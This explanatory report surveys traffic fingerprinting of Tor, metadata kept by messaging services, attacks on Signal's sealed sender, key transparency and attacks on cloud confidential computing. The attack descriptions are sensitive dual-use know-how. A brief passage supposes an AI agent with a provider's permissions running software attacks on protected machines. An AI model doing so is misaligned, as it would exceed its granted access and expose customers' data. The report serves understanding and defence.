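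In laboratory tests, many website fingerprinting attacks identify more than 90 percent of visits. In a 2022 paper, Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso studied these attacks using real Tor traffic. They trained a classifier at an exit relay, where they could see which domains people visited, and tested it at a guard. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, report that the classifier's accuracy exceeded 95 percent with five popular sites but fell below 80 percent with 25. Cherubin and his coauthors concluded that fingerprinting could work against a few chosen sites but would be hard to use on a large scale.

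Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, argue that this experiment handicapped the attacker. An exit relay sees only the domain, so the experiment treated all of a site's pages as one class, although they produce different traffic. Some classes had as few as ten training examples. A real attacker can open the pages it cares about and record as many examples as it likes.

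The researchers therefore ran their own guard relay in Canada. Computers in Canada, Australia and Britain opened 103 chosen pages at least 200 times each through that relay. For background traffic, the researchers recorded real Tor users without storing their IP addresses or trying to identify their destinations. The project yielded more than 800,000 recordings, but the main result uses an earlier part with about 80,000 recordings of real users.

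The best classifier, trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. These figures assume ten other page loads for every load of a chosen page, a base rate of about 9 percent. When Shadbeh and colleagues removed the information that only a guard has, to approximate what a carrier sees, precision was still 0.936 and recall 0.905.

Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network from 2018 that uses only the direction of each cell, performed best. Two newer attacks that rely more on timing had recalls of 3 percent or less in this test. A round trip to the guard took 223 milliseconds from the Australian computer and 68 from the Canadian one, so the timing patterns learned in one country did not carry over to the other. Both attacks recovered when the training data came from both countries. A carrier that trains on its own network would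 have less of this problem.

Tor has since introduced Conflux, which splits a page load across two guards. For a guard that sees only one of the two paths, this cut the best classifier's recall to 0.287 and its precision to 0.558. Conflux does not hinder the user's carrier, which sees both paths.

### The effect of the base rate

Precision depends on how rare the target is. If r is the number of other page loads for each load of a chosen page, then

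precision = recall / (recall + r × false-positive rate)

The full formula in Shadbeh and colleagues also includes a term for cases where the classifier mistakes one chosen page for another. If every error were instead a false alarm, their precision of 0.956 at r = 10 would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.42 percent. The next table applies that rate and the same recall to rarer targets.

| Other page loads per chosen one | False alarms per chosen page load | Precision |
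|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 42 | 2% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. The reported precision of 0.987 at r = 1 makes it possible to calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. The false-positive rate is about 0.34 percent, and using it raises the precision in the last row only to 2.7 percent.

If a carrier scanned a million page loads, of which 100 were of the chosen pages, it would flag 92 of those and more than 4,200 others. The list would be useless as evidence against anyone on it, but it would contain most of the real cases and be less than half a percent as long as the full record. It could therefore still help an operator that has an easy way to check each entry.

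A stricter threshold raises precision, but not enough for such a search. The strictest setting that Shadbeh and colleagues examined had a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent. If recall at that setting were 75 percent, precision in the last row would be about 13 percent. With recall fixed at 90 percent, increasing the number of background recordings in training from 2,000 to 20,000 also cut the false-positive rate, from about 0.8 to 0.2 percent.

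Observing the same person repeatedly could help much more. A visit to the chosen page is about 220 times as likely to be flagged as a visit to another page. Suppose the carrier observes two page loads per person, and one person in 10,000 opened the chosen page both times while everyone else opened other pages. The probability that a flagged person opened the chosen page is 2 percent after one flag and above 80 percent after a second, provided the errors are independent.

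False alarms often repeat, because someone who reads a harmless page every day will trigger the same false alarm each time if the page resembles a chosen one. The carrier must also count the page loads it did not flag. A person who opens 100 pages a day would trigger about 13 false alarms a month at this rate, so two flags in a month are not evidence that the person visited a chosen page.

An observer can also start with a higher base rate. If investigators suspect that one of a dozen people runs a forum, the odds are close to those in the first row of the table. Fingerprinting is therefore much better for checking a suspicion about a particular person than for searching all of a carrier's traffic for unknown people.

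### Shortcuts and inflated accuracy

Many published classifiers read the raw bytes of packets instead of only their sizes and times, and some of their reported accuracy is false. The main cause is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in real traffic. For example, TCP numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point, so if packets from one connection end up in both the training and the test data, the classifier can recognize the connection by the leading digits of these numbers and repeat the answer it learned.

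*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) retested several such classifiers, whose reported accuracies were as high as 98 percent. When all packets from a connection were kept together in either the training or the test data, accuracy at identifying 120 websites barely reached 40 percent. It fell below 30 percent when the programs were also kept from relearning the task from scratch on labeled data. Forty percent is still far better than chance, which is below 1 percent, and the programs had only single packets to work with. But a simple conventional classifier did as well as or better than any of them.

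Bad data made other results meaningless. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that several datasets used in many studies of encrypted traffic contained mostly unencrypted traffic. In one widely used VPN dataset, 98.9 percent of sessions were unencrypted. Many programs also read enough of each connection to include the site's name in the SNI, which researchers often use to label the data.

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller effects when it blanked or randomized suspected shortcuts in six datasets. Accuracy usually fell by a few percentage points and sometimes rose. On a sample of 18 websites, removing IP addresses and port numbers lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 97.3 percent. But the researchers removed only one kind of shortcut at a time, so the programs could still use the others.

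*When Handshakes Go Dark* (November 2026) compares classifiers on traffic with the site names removed. One of them, LEXNet, was still 79 percent accurate on a standard collection of TLS 1.3 website traffic. The paper concludes that the useful information in such traffic lies mainly in the sequence of packets rather than in their bytes.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the attacks on chatbots and Tor, because their classifiers don't use the bytes as input. Their weak point is that the tests may not resemble ordinary use. Deng and colleagues retested 11 fingerprinting attacks under harder conditions. When users had two to five tabs open at once, the best attack was right 64 percent of the time, and none of the others was right more than 41 percent of the time. On a collection of real Tor traffic, precision was at most 50 percent, even when half the visits were to monitored sites.

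The last figure is much worse than what Shadbeh and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels, since that collection, like the data in the 2022 study, comes from exit relays and is labeled only by domain. Attackers who record their own examples avoid that problem, but their classifiers still go out of date. In Shadbeh and colleagues' experiment, recall for Deep Fingerprinting fell from 95 to 58 percent in six months as the pages changed. Recording the pages again would fix this, but a longer list takes more work to record.

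Overlapping tabs are a harder problem for a carrier than for a guard. Tor normally uses a separate circuit for each site a user opens, and the guard can tell the circuits apart, while the carrier sees them mixed together. The test that approximated a carrier's view used automated page loads and left out the parallel tabs and interrupted visits of ordinary browsing, so its precision of 0.936 is probably higher than a carrier would achieve with real customers.

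## End-to-end encryption: what a messaging service still learns

If a messaging service relies on TLS alone, its server can read every message it passes on, just as a CDN can read web requests. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the service relays ciphertext that it can't decrypt. A service that encrypts stored messages with its own key isn't end-to-end encrypted, however strong the cipher, because it can still decrypt them. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage are end-to-end encrypted by default, but they differ considerably in what other data they collect.

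### One message from phone to phone

When Alice installs Signal, her phone generates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a public key, which it uploads to Signal's directory. Bob's phone does the same. Before Alice's first message to Bob, her phone fetches his public key from the directory, so Signal can see that someone at Alice's IP address is about to contact Bob.

Alice's phone then encrypts the message. *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) found that Signal padded each message to a multiple of 160 bytes before encrypting it, so "yes" and "not until Tuesday" were the same size. The service can still see that a long message is larger than a short one, and that a photo is larger than either.

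The phone uploads the ciphertext to the service's server, which needs the recipient's account to deliver it. The service also learns the time, the padded size and the IP address the message came from. Most services learn the sender's account too. If Bob's phone is off, the server stores the ciphertext until the phone reconnects, and the service then learns when Bob came online and from where. After receiving the message, Bob's phone automatically returns a delivery receipt, which the server relays like any other message.

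Some services also keep a list of each group's members. A service that doesn't must still deliver each group message to every member at nearly the same moment, so its operator could work out who is in the group.

If Bob's app is closed, the service asks Apple or Google to wake it with a push notification. The service addresses the notification with a push token, which identifies one app on one device. Apple or Google therefore learns which app on Bob's phone received something, and when. Signal's notifications contain no message text, and the app fetches the message after it wakes. However, Information Age's *Apple hands Australian notification data to law enforcement* cites research from 2024 that found Skype, Discord and WeChat passed message content to Google's push service.

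Police mostly use push tokens to identify people. In one case, the FBI got a token from the encrypted messenger TeleGuard, and Google matched it to six accounts, one of which included the name of a man later charged with child abuse. According to Information Age, Apple has granted 958 of the 1,408 requests for token data it has reported, which covered 4,462 tokens. The FBI has also recovered deleted Signal messages from an iPhone's notification log, but it needed the phone itself, where Signal had already decrypted the messages to display them.

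### What the services hand over

Responses to legal demands are good evidence of what a service stores, because a company that withholds records from a court risks penalties. In March 2026 Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena that requested only the creation and last connection dates of accounts for 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had nothing from the relevant period for another 24. It supplied the dates for the remaining six. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight such disclosures between 2016 and November 2026, and in 2021 Signal said these two timestamps were all it could provide.

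WhatsApp stores much more. The European privacy policy that WhatsApp (2026) put into effect in July covers the times people send and receive messages, their IP addresses, their groups and the contacts they upload. Apple is somewhere in between. Its *Legal Process Guidelines*, from October 2025, say it has no logs of iMessage conversations. Apple does log a device's checks on whether a phone number or email address can receive iMessages. Such a check may come from the Contacts app, so it doesn't show that anyone wrote a message.

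| | Signal | WhatsApp | Apple (iMessage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | Not readable | Not readable, unless a user reports it | Not readable in transit, but readable in standard iCloud backups |
| Times | Account creation and last connection | Sending and receiving of messages and calls | Address lookups, for up to 25 days |
| Contacts | None | Uploaded address book, blocked users | Contacts the user stores in iCloud |
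| Groups | None | Membership, names and descriptions | No separate record listed |
| IP addresses | None supplied | Yes | iCloud connections, for up to 25 days |

A service's operator can observe more than the service normally stores. WhatsApp does not ordinarily keep transaction logs of delivered messages, according to its guide for police, a copy of which is hosted on Blunt Force Media's *WhatsApp* page. But under a pen register, an order to record who communicates with whom, WhatsApp supplied the source and destination of a target's messages every 15 minutes, according to an FBI guide described in Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data*. This data was already passing through the servers, so WhatsApp only had to start keeping it.

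The same is true of Signal to a lesser degree. Its answers to subpoenas are short because it chooses not to record the recipients, times and IP addresses that its servers handle. An operator that wanted those records could collect them by passive observation, without breaking the encryption.

### Sealed sender and the attack on it

Signal has tried to reduce the information its servers handle. Its *Technology preview* (jlund, 2018) announced sealed sender as a step toward hiding who is messaging whom. Alice's phone puts her name inside the encrypted part of the message and uploads it without logging in to her account. The server sees that the message is for Bob, but only Bob's phone can decrypt the sender's name. To limit spam, Alice's phone must also prove that it has a delivery token, which Bob's phone gives to his contacts.

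Martiny and colleagues showed that this protection fails over the course of a conversation, even if Alice hides her IP address with a VPN or Tor. Their attack uses delivery receipts, which users could not switch off. On the phones they tested, the median time between sending a message and getting its receipt was 1.48 seconds. So whenever Alice writes to Bob, the server receives a message for Bob and, about a second later, one for Alice.

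To find out who is writing to Bob, the operator keeps a score for every user. Each time Bob receives a message, everyone who receives a message in the following second gains a point. The operator then picks a second at random, and everyone who receives a message in that second loses a point. Busy accounts gain and lose points at the same rate, so their scores stay near zero. If Alice is writing to Bob, her score keeps rising because she receives messages more often just after he does than at random times.

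Martiny and colleagues had no access to Signal's servers, so they tested the attack in a simulation with a million users and 800 messages per second. When only Alice was writing to Bob, she had the highest score within five messages. So few are enough because an unrelated user has only a 0.08 percent chance of receiving a message in any one second. If traffic were completely random, fewer than one unrelated user on average would receive something after both of Alice's first two messages, and the chance that any unrelated user would do so after all of her first three is about 1 in 2,000.

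With five other people writing to Bob, it took about 60 sampled seconds to identify them all, half of which followed a message to Bob. Martiny and colleagues also proved a general lower bound on the probability that Alice outranks every unrelated user:

probability ≥ 1 − m / cⁿ, where c = exp((t − r)² / 4)

Here m is the number of users and n is the number of messages to Bob that the operator has sampled, each paired with a random second. Alice's chance of receiving something just after a message to Bob is t, and her chance in a random second is r. If t is close to 1 and r close to 0, 74 messages are enough for 99 percent certainty among a million users. Ten times as many users would require only about nine more messages, so a large user base does little to hide people.

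The simulation gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate for Signal, because real conversations are less regular and the model leaves out group chats. But a long exchange between two people would probably still reveal the sender. Martiny and colleagues tried delaying receipts by up to an hour, which would make the receipts nearly useless. With 500,000 users, the attack still succeeded after 60 messages.

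"Improving Signal's Sealed Sender" proposes that Alice open an anonymous mailbox with a new key and ask Bob, inside the encrypted message, to reply there. The server would then see replies going to a mailbox with no link to her account. The paper estimates that the extra cryptography would cost about $40 a month for 10 million mailboxes a day, though a working version would also need a good deal of engineering.

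### Why hiding metadata costs more

A phone can encrypt a message in almost no time, but hiding who sent it to whom is harder because the server has to deliver it. In a mix network, each mix holds messages until it has collected a batch from many senders, then shuffles them and sends them out together, so that an observer can't match incoming messages to outgoing ones. If few people are writing, either the wait is long or the batch is small and hides little. Users can send dummy messages to fill the batches, but these use bandwidth and battery. If Alice writes to Bob every day, an observer can still compare many batches and notice that Bob receives something whenever she sends. The attack on sealed sender adapts this older method.

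Contact discovery, which shows a new user who in her address book already uses the service, has a similar problem. The obvious method is to upload all her contacts' numbers. Hashing them, which replaces each number with a scrambled value, hardly helps, because there are only about ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and a computer can hash them all. A private lookup has to hide from the server which entries it reads. The simplest way is to go through the whole directory for every query, because skipping an entry would reveal that the user hadn't asked about it. Signal reduces this work by running the lookup in hardware-protected memory.

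### False keys and key transparency

All of this assumes that Alice has Bob's real key. She got it from the service's directory, and a dishonest operator could give her one of its own and sit between her and Bob, like the hub that ran separate key exchanges with them. Until recently, users could catch this active interference only by comparing "safety numbers" (codes derived from both users' keys) in person or over another channel, and few people do so.

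Key transparency automates the check. The operator must publish every key change in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains the version that Signal launched in August 2026. Bob's phone regularly looks up his own entry and warns him if it finds a key that isn't his. Alice's phone can look up the same entry and confirm that it matches the key she is using. The log is indexed, so a phone needs to examine at most about 30 entries in a log of a billion.

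The operator could still cheat by showing Alice one log and Bob another. To prevent this, outside auditors check that each version of the log extends the previous one, and they never sign two conflicting versions. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm, says Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Trail of Bits itself, Cloudflare and Signal. Scrambled values in the log hide phone numbers and keys from the auditors.

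The app accepts signatures up to seven days old, so a malicious server could show two different logs for at most a week before warnings appeared. A false key placed openly in the log would go undetected until the victim's phone next checked. In both cases, the operator could read messages in the meantime. Key transparency therefore strongly deters replacing keys on a large scale, because millions of phones would show warnings, but it is a weaker deterrent to a brief attack by someone who doesn't mind being discovered later.

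The log also can't show whether the person using an account is its owner. If someone takes over Bob's account and registers a new key, the log correctly lists that key. Signal's version checks Alice's own entry automatically, but she has to tap a button to check Bob's, and that check works only if she has his phone number.

WhatsApp introduced key transparency in 2023, and Cloudflare began auditing its log in 2024. Messenger followed in November 2025 for one-on-one chats. Meta's *Key Transparency Comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that the log publishes an update about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys, and already holds billions. The keys change so often partly because each device has its own, which also makes checking them by hand impractical for most people.

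### Updates, backups and reports

The app that checks the log comes from the same company that runs the directory. An update could skip the check or copy each message after decrypting it. Signal publishes its source code, and on Android anyone can compile it and compare the result with the app in the store. Such comparisons make it risky to ship such an update to everyone, but they offer less protection to a user whose phone received a special version that no one else examined. WhatsApp's code is not public, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer the app to see what it does.

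Backups are a more ordinary way for messages to become readable. WhatsApp can store chats in a user's iCloud or Google account, with optional encryption. Without it, the backup is only as private as the cloud account. Apple keeps the keys to standard iCloud backups, which can include iMessages, and will hand over their contents in response to a search warrant. If a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple no longer has the key to the backup. Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain* reports that the FBI could get limited message content from three of nine apps, including iMessage and WhatsApp. A user who encrypts their own backups can still be exposed by the backups of the people they message.

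A recipient can also disclose messages to the service. When someone reports a WhatsApp message as abusive, their phone sends it to the company, where reviewers may read it.

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026) reported that former contractors had told federal agents that they and some Meta staff had "unfettered" access to WhatsApp messages. Meta denies it. The Commerce Department abruptly closed its inquiry, according to La República's *Meta desestimó la demanda por las acusaciones de privacidad de WhatsApp* (2026). Users have also sued, and Levine's *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026) notes that a motion to dismiss their amended complaint was pending in September. Evidence that a contractor had read some messages would not prove the claim, since reviewers do see messages that users report. Proof would require evidence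 of access to messages that no user had reported or backed up, such as a hidden function in the app.

### AI assistants at the endpoint

An AI assistant that summarizes a chat or drafts a reply has to read the chat first. If the model runs on Bob's phone, the text stays there. If it runs on a company's server, Bob's phone decrypts the messages and sends them to the server over a separate connection. The company can then normally read what Alice wrote, and she may not know it, even though the encryption between her and Bob is intact.

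*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), by Mallory Knodel and colleagues, examines when a service with AI features may still call itself end-to-end encrypted. It concludes that using people's encrypted messages to train a shared model is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. One concern is that models can reproduce parts of their training data to other users. For summaries and similar features, Knodel and colleagues recommend processing messages on the user's device whenever possible. If processing happens elsewhere, no third party must be able to see or use the messages, and the messages must be used only to fulfill that user's request. The paper also recommends that assistants generally be off until the user turns them on, but acknowledges that consent is difficult in a group, where one member's choice affects everyone.

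Meta thinks it can meet such conditions on a server with Private Processing, which it announced in April 2025. The system lets WhatsApp users ask for summaries of unread messages or help with writing. The phone checks which software is running on protected hardware, designed so that Meta can't see inside, and then sends the messages there. To hide the user's IP address, an outside company relays the request. The system is designed to keep no messages afterward. The feature is optional, and a separate setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, lets people in a chat stop others from using its messages with AI features.

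Private Processing protects a chat far better than sending it to an ordinary AI service, but its guarantee differs from the one WhatsApp gives for messages in transit, where the server never has the key. Private Processing puts readable text on a machine in Meta's data center, and the text's secrecy depends on the hardware and the software Meta loads onto it. Whether this meets Knodel and colleagues' condition that no third party can see the messages depends on how much one trusts those protections. Running the model on the phone avoids this question but requires a smaller model.

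Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, raised a broader objection in March 2025. She warned that AI agents acting for a user need access to many apps at once, including messages, and would probably send much of that data to a server for processing. She said this would break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. A messaging service couldn't protect its users from such an agent by declining to build an assistant, because the agent would read the chat from outside the app.

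Signal faced a version of this problem with Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so users can search what they have seen. In May 2025, Signal changed its Windows app to block screenshots by default, using a setting meant for copyrighted video. Signal warned that this could interfere with screen readers for blind users, and complained that Microsoft had given it no better option. The setting also protects only the computer it is on, so Alice's messages may still reach an assistant on Bob's computer.

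## Cloud storage and confidential computing: what the provider can read

A cloud provider can store a file without reading it. But to search files, run databases or train models for customers, its servers usually need unencrypted data, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. What the provider can read therefore depends on who controls the keys to the stored data and on what protects the memory of the machine that processes it.

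### Who can decrypt stored data

Cloud storage usually uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The provider stores the encrypted data key next to the file. A server needs the decrypted data key to read the file, so whoever controls the wrapping key determines who can read the stored data.

By default, the provider creates and keeps the wrapping key, so it can decrypt the customer's files at any time, including when a court orders it to.

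A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer creates and controls, usually inside the provider's own key service. Tenable's *Understanding Customer Managed Encryption Keys (CMKs) in AWS, Azure and GCP* explains that the customer decides which people and programs may use the key and for what. The key often sits in a hardware security module, a device designed never to release its keys. The customer can disable the key, which makes the stored files unreadable, and can check a log for unexpected uses. However, the provider runs the key service and writes the log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Cloud Native Key Management Right for You* warns that a government may compel a provider to hand over keys or data and forbid it to tell the customer.

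The customer can also keep the wrapping key outside the provider's systems. With its External Key Manager, Google Cloud never stores the key and has to contact an outside key manager for each request. Google Cloud's *Key Access Justifications* describes an added feature that attaches a reason to every request, so that the customer can decide whether to refuse it. As long as the customer refuses, Google can't decrypt the stored data, even if a court orders it to. The customer still depends on Google to give the true reason, and Google makes what it calls an integrity commitment to do so.

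If the customer encrypts files on its own device and keeps the key there, the provider sees only how large each file is and when the customer uploads or opens it. It can't search or preview the files, or recover them if the customer loses the key.

### Microsoft and the BitLocker keys

In a 2025 case, Microsoft gave the FBI a set of keys for BitLocker, its disk encryption, which is on by default on many Windows computers. Each disk has a recovery key for owners who get locked out, and Windows normally sends a copy of it to Microsoft's cloud (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Microsoft gave FBI a set of BitLocker encryption keys*).

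Microsoft gave the FBI the BitLocker recovery keys to three laptops that the FBI had seized in a fraud investigation in Guam, after the FBI obtained a search warrant for the keys. Forbes reported this in January 2026, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* calls it the first known case of its kind. Microsoft says it gets about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year.

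The FBI probably could not have got past the BitLocker encryption without the keys. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another federal agency, said the agency had no tools that could break into BitLocker devices.

Microsoft had the keys to these laptops' disks but not the disks themselves, so it could not have read them on its own. A provider that stores a customer's files under its own wrapping key has both the key and the encrypted files, so it can read them without anyone else's help.

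### Why readable data ends up in memory

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient database in the cloud under a customer-managed key, and a doctor looks up a patient. The database server asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The key service checks that the server has permission and returns the decrypted data key, which the server uses to decrypt part of the database and find the record. The customer-managed key never left the hardware module, but the server's memory now contains both the data key and the patient's record.

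Edgeless Systems' *Bring your own key (BYOK) was a lie* argues that because the provider's services perform the encryption and decryption, anyone who can access those services' memory can take the keys. Edgeless sells confidential computing and so has an interest in the argument, but Google's documentation supports it. Google also lets customers supply their own key with each request, and Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys* states that the raw key goes into the storage system's memory. An external key manager doesn't solve the problem either, because once it approves a request, the server still needs a working data key and readable data. If the customer later withdraws approval, copies already made are not affected.

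Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share a physical server. The hypervisor, the software that divides the server among them, can read all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory. Providers routinely use this ability to copy a running machine from one server to another. An operator could save such a copy without changing any software or keys, so this is passive observation. Only company policy, access controls and contracts prevent it.

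| Who controls the wrapping key | Stored data | Data in use on an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Readable at any time | Readable |
| Customer, in the provider's key service | Readable while the key is enabled | Readable |
| Customer, outside the provider | Readable only after the customer approves | Readable after approval |
| Customer, on its own device | Not readable | Not readable, but the server can't process it |

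### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to change the last column of the table. The two main versions for cloud servers, Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), both protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor underneath it.

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Data becomes readable only inside the processor, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets ciphertext.

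Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting memory or moving it around, which can be enough to make a program misbehave, so the processor also controls access to memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) explains that AMD's chips keep a table with the security settings of every 4-kilobyte page of memory, and that the hardware checks it whenever anything tries to use a page. A small security processor on the same chip, running software that only AMD can sign, sets up the table. Intel gives a similar job to a signed software module that the hypervisor can't alter.

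A dishonest provider could rent out an ordinary machine and call it protected. Attestation gives the customer a way to check remotely. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads. It then signs a report containing the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

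The customer should release its data key only after that check. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes an example built on Microsoft's cloud with Intel TDX. A virtual machine has to decrypt an AI model and run it on sample health data. It first creates a public and a private key and includes the public key in its attestation report. A verification service run by Intel checks the report and returns a signed token. The virtual machine sends the token to a key broker, a program that applies the data owner's rules about which software may have the data key. If the token satisfies those rules, the broker encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. Microsoft's network could carry the whole exchange without Microsoft learning the data key, because only the protected virtual machine has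 the private key needed to decrypt the reply.

This works only if someone other than the provider verifies the reports. If the hospital lets its cloud provider both verify them and hold the data key, it is relying on the provider's word again.

Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA shipped its first GPU with a confidential mode, the H100, in 2023. The GPU produces its own attestation report. Data travels encrypted between the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so the protection depends on both chips.

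Schneier describes the result as a separation of roles. In the NIST example, Microsoft runs the chip, Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. This shifts some of the customer's trust from Microsoft to Intel. The customer must also trust the program inside the virtual machine. Attestation identifies that program but does not show that it is safe, so a protected program that sends its data to the provider will still pass every check.

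Attestation can also leave a client connected to the wrong server. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised one without the client noticing. Attestation reports prove what software a server runs but not where it is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI summaries, among those affected.

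### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. To address the problem of trusting the program, Apple publishes the software its servers run and records each version in a public log, much like the key logs that Signal and WhatsApp use. Before sending a request, the phone checks the attestation of the available servers and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. A version made to spy on users would therefore have to appear in the log, where researchers could examine it.

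Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to inspect a running server, such as remote login. The server is supposed to delete the request after answering it. As with Meta's Private Processing, an outside company hides the user's IP address, which makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a server that someone has tampered with.

However, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and signs the attestations, so these roles are not separated. It relies largely on procedures to guard against physical tampering. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and fits a switch that detects opening. Outsiders can check the published software much more easily than they can check those procedures.

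### What the provider still sees

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the provider knows who rents a confidential machine, because it bills the customer. It knows how many processors and how much memory the machine has, whether it includes GPUs, and when it starts and stops. The provider also carries the machine's network traffic, so it sees which addresses the machine communicates with and the size and timing of the traffic. If the machine keeps its files on the provider's disks, the provider sees which encrypted blocks the machine reads or writes, and when.

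The provider of the hospital's database could tell that the hospital exchanges data with a particular laboratory every night. If the database reads the same few blocks every morning, the provider could guess that someone is following one patient closely, but not which patient. These inferences have the same weaknesses as other traffic analysis. A database may also keep frequently read records in its own protected memory, so the provider sees no disk access when they are read.

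The hypervisor can also observe how the machine uses shared hardware. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who observed protected machines through the controls that servers use to divide cache and memory bandwidth. AMD regards this as outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Such observations can expose secrets. In the 2024 CounterSEVeillance attack, researchers recovered the secret key behind a user's one-time login codes, and SecurityWeek noted that the cloud provider would be the most obvious party to carry out the attack. Well-written cryptographic software avoids much of this leakage by taking the same steps whatever the secret is, but most ordinary programs do not.

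### Attacks that need physical access

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could defeat the confidential-computing protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic. It cost less than $1,000, mostly because they bought second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

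The device records only ciphertext, but an observer can tell when a value repeats because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. The chip makers chose this method to protect up to a terabyte of memory at full speed. By watching for repeats while an Intel processor signed a report, Chuang and colleagues recovered a key that Intel's attestation depends on. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's own checks rated it as trustworthy.

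They could use that key to sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Until the chip maker revokes a stolen key, an attacker can use it to vouch for other machines, which puts the customers of those machines at risk too.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, since physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. The Hacker News reported that Intel took the same position and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Schneier objects that this technology is supposed to withstand physical access.

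AMD's documents already excluded physical attacks before TEE.fail, so AMD has not broken a written promise. But customers usually buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues advise users to "ensure they trust their cloud". Some services have begun to check that a machine is in a known data center. This helps blockchain networks, where a stranger may be running the server at home, but it does not protect customers from the data center's owner.

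The provider would still have to send someone to the rack with a device, which is slower and easier to notice than copying an ordinary machine's memory from a console. A newer attack, *DDRop*, reduces that difference. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed it in September. It uses a board with $159 worth of parts that makes a server's memory ignore selected updates, so the processor goes on using old data, which still decrypts correctly. Installing the board takes minutes, and the attacker can do everything else in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers forged attestation reports and, in the default mode, read the memory of another protected machine. They list rogue technicians, tampering during shipping, and legal orders as ways the board might get installed.

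### Attacks by software alone

An operator that is only software, such as an AI agent with a provider's permissions, can't plug in a board. Unless a person has already plugged one in, the operator would need an attack that works from the hypervisor and the server's other software. Researchers published at least five such attacks against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker must control | Result |
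|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Hypervisor | Runs code inside the protected machine |
| Fabricked | April | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and changes memory, forges attestation |
| Staleus | August | Hypervisor | Reads and changes memory, forges attestation data |
| Mior | November | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Reads and changes memory, forges attestation |
| Skyfall | November | Hypervisor | Reads processor registers and some memory |

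The BIOS is the built-in software that starts the server. A provider can normally replace it over its management network, so attacks that require replacing the BIOS can be done without physical access to the server.

*StackWarp* (2026), a paper from the German research center CISPA, explains how a hypervisor can interfere with a program without directly reading its encrypted memory. An undocumented setting in AMD's processors lets the hypervisor shift the stack pointer, which a program uses to keep track of its temporary data and where to continue next. Shifting it at the right moment can make the program skip a step, such as checking a password. The researchers got past a login this way and also reconstructed a private encryption key.

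Fabricked, Staleus and Mior are attacks from ETH Zurich that interfere with AMD's security processor. In Fabricked, the attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's entries in the page table never reach memory. The processor reports that protection is on, but the table is blank. *Staleus* makes the security processor work from outdated data. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) report that it succeeds every time and needs only the hypervisor.

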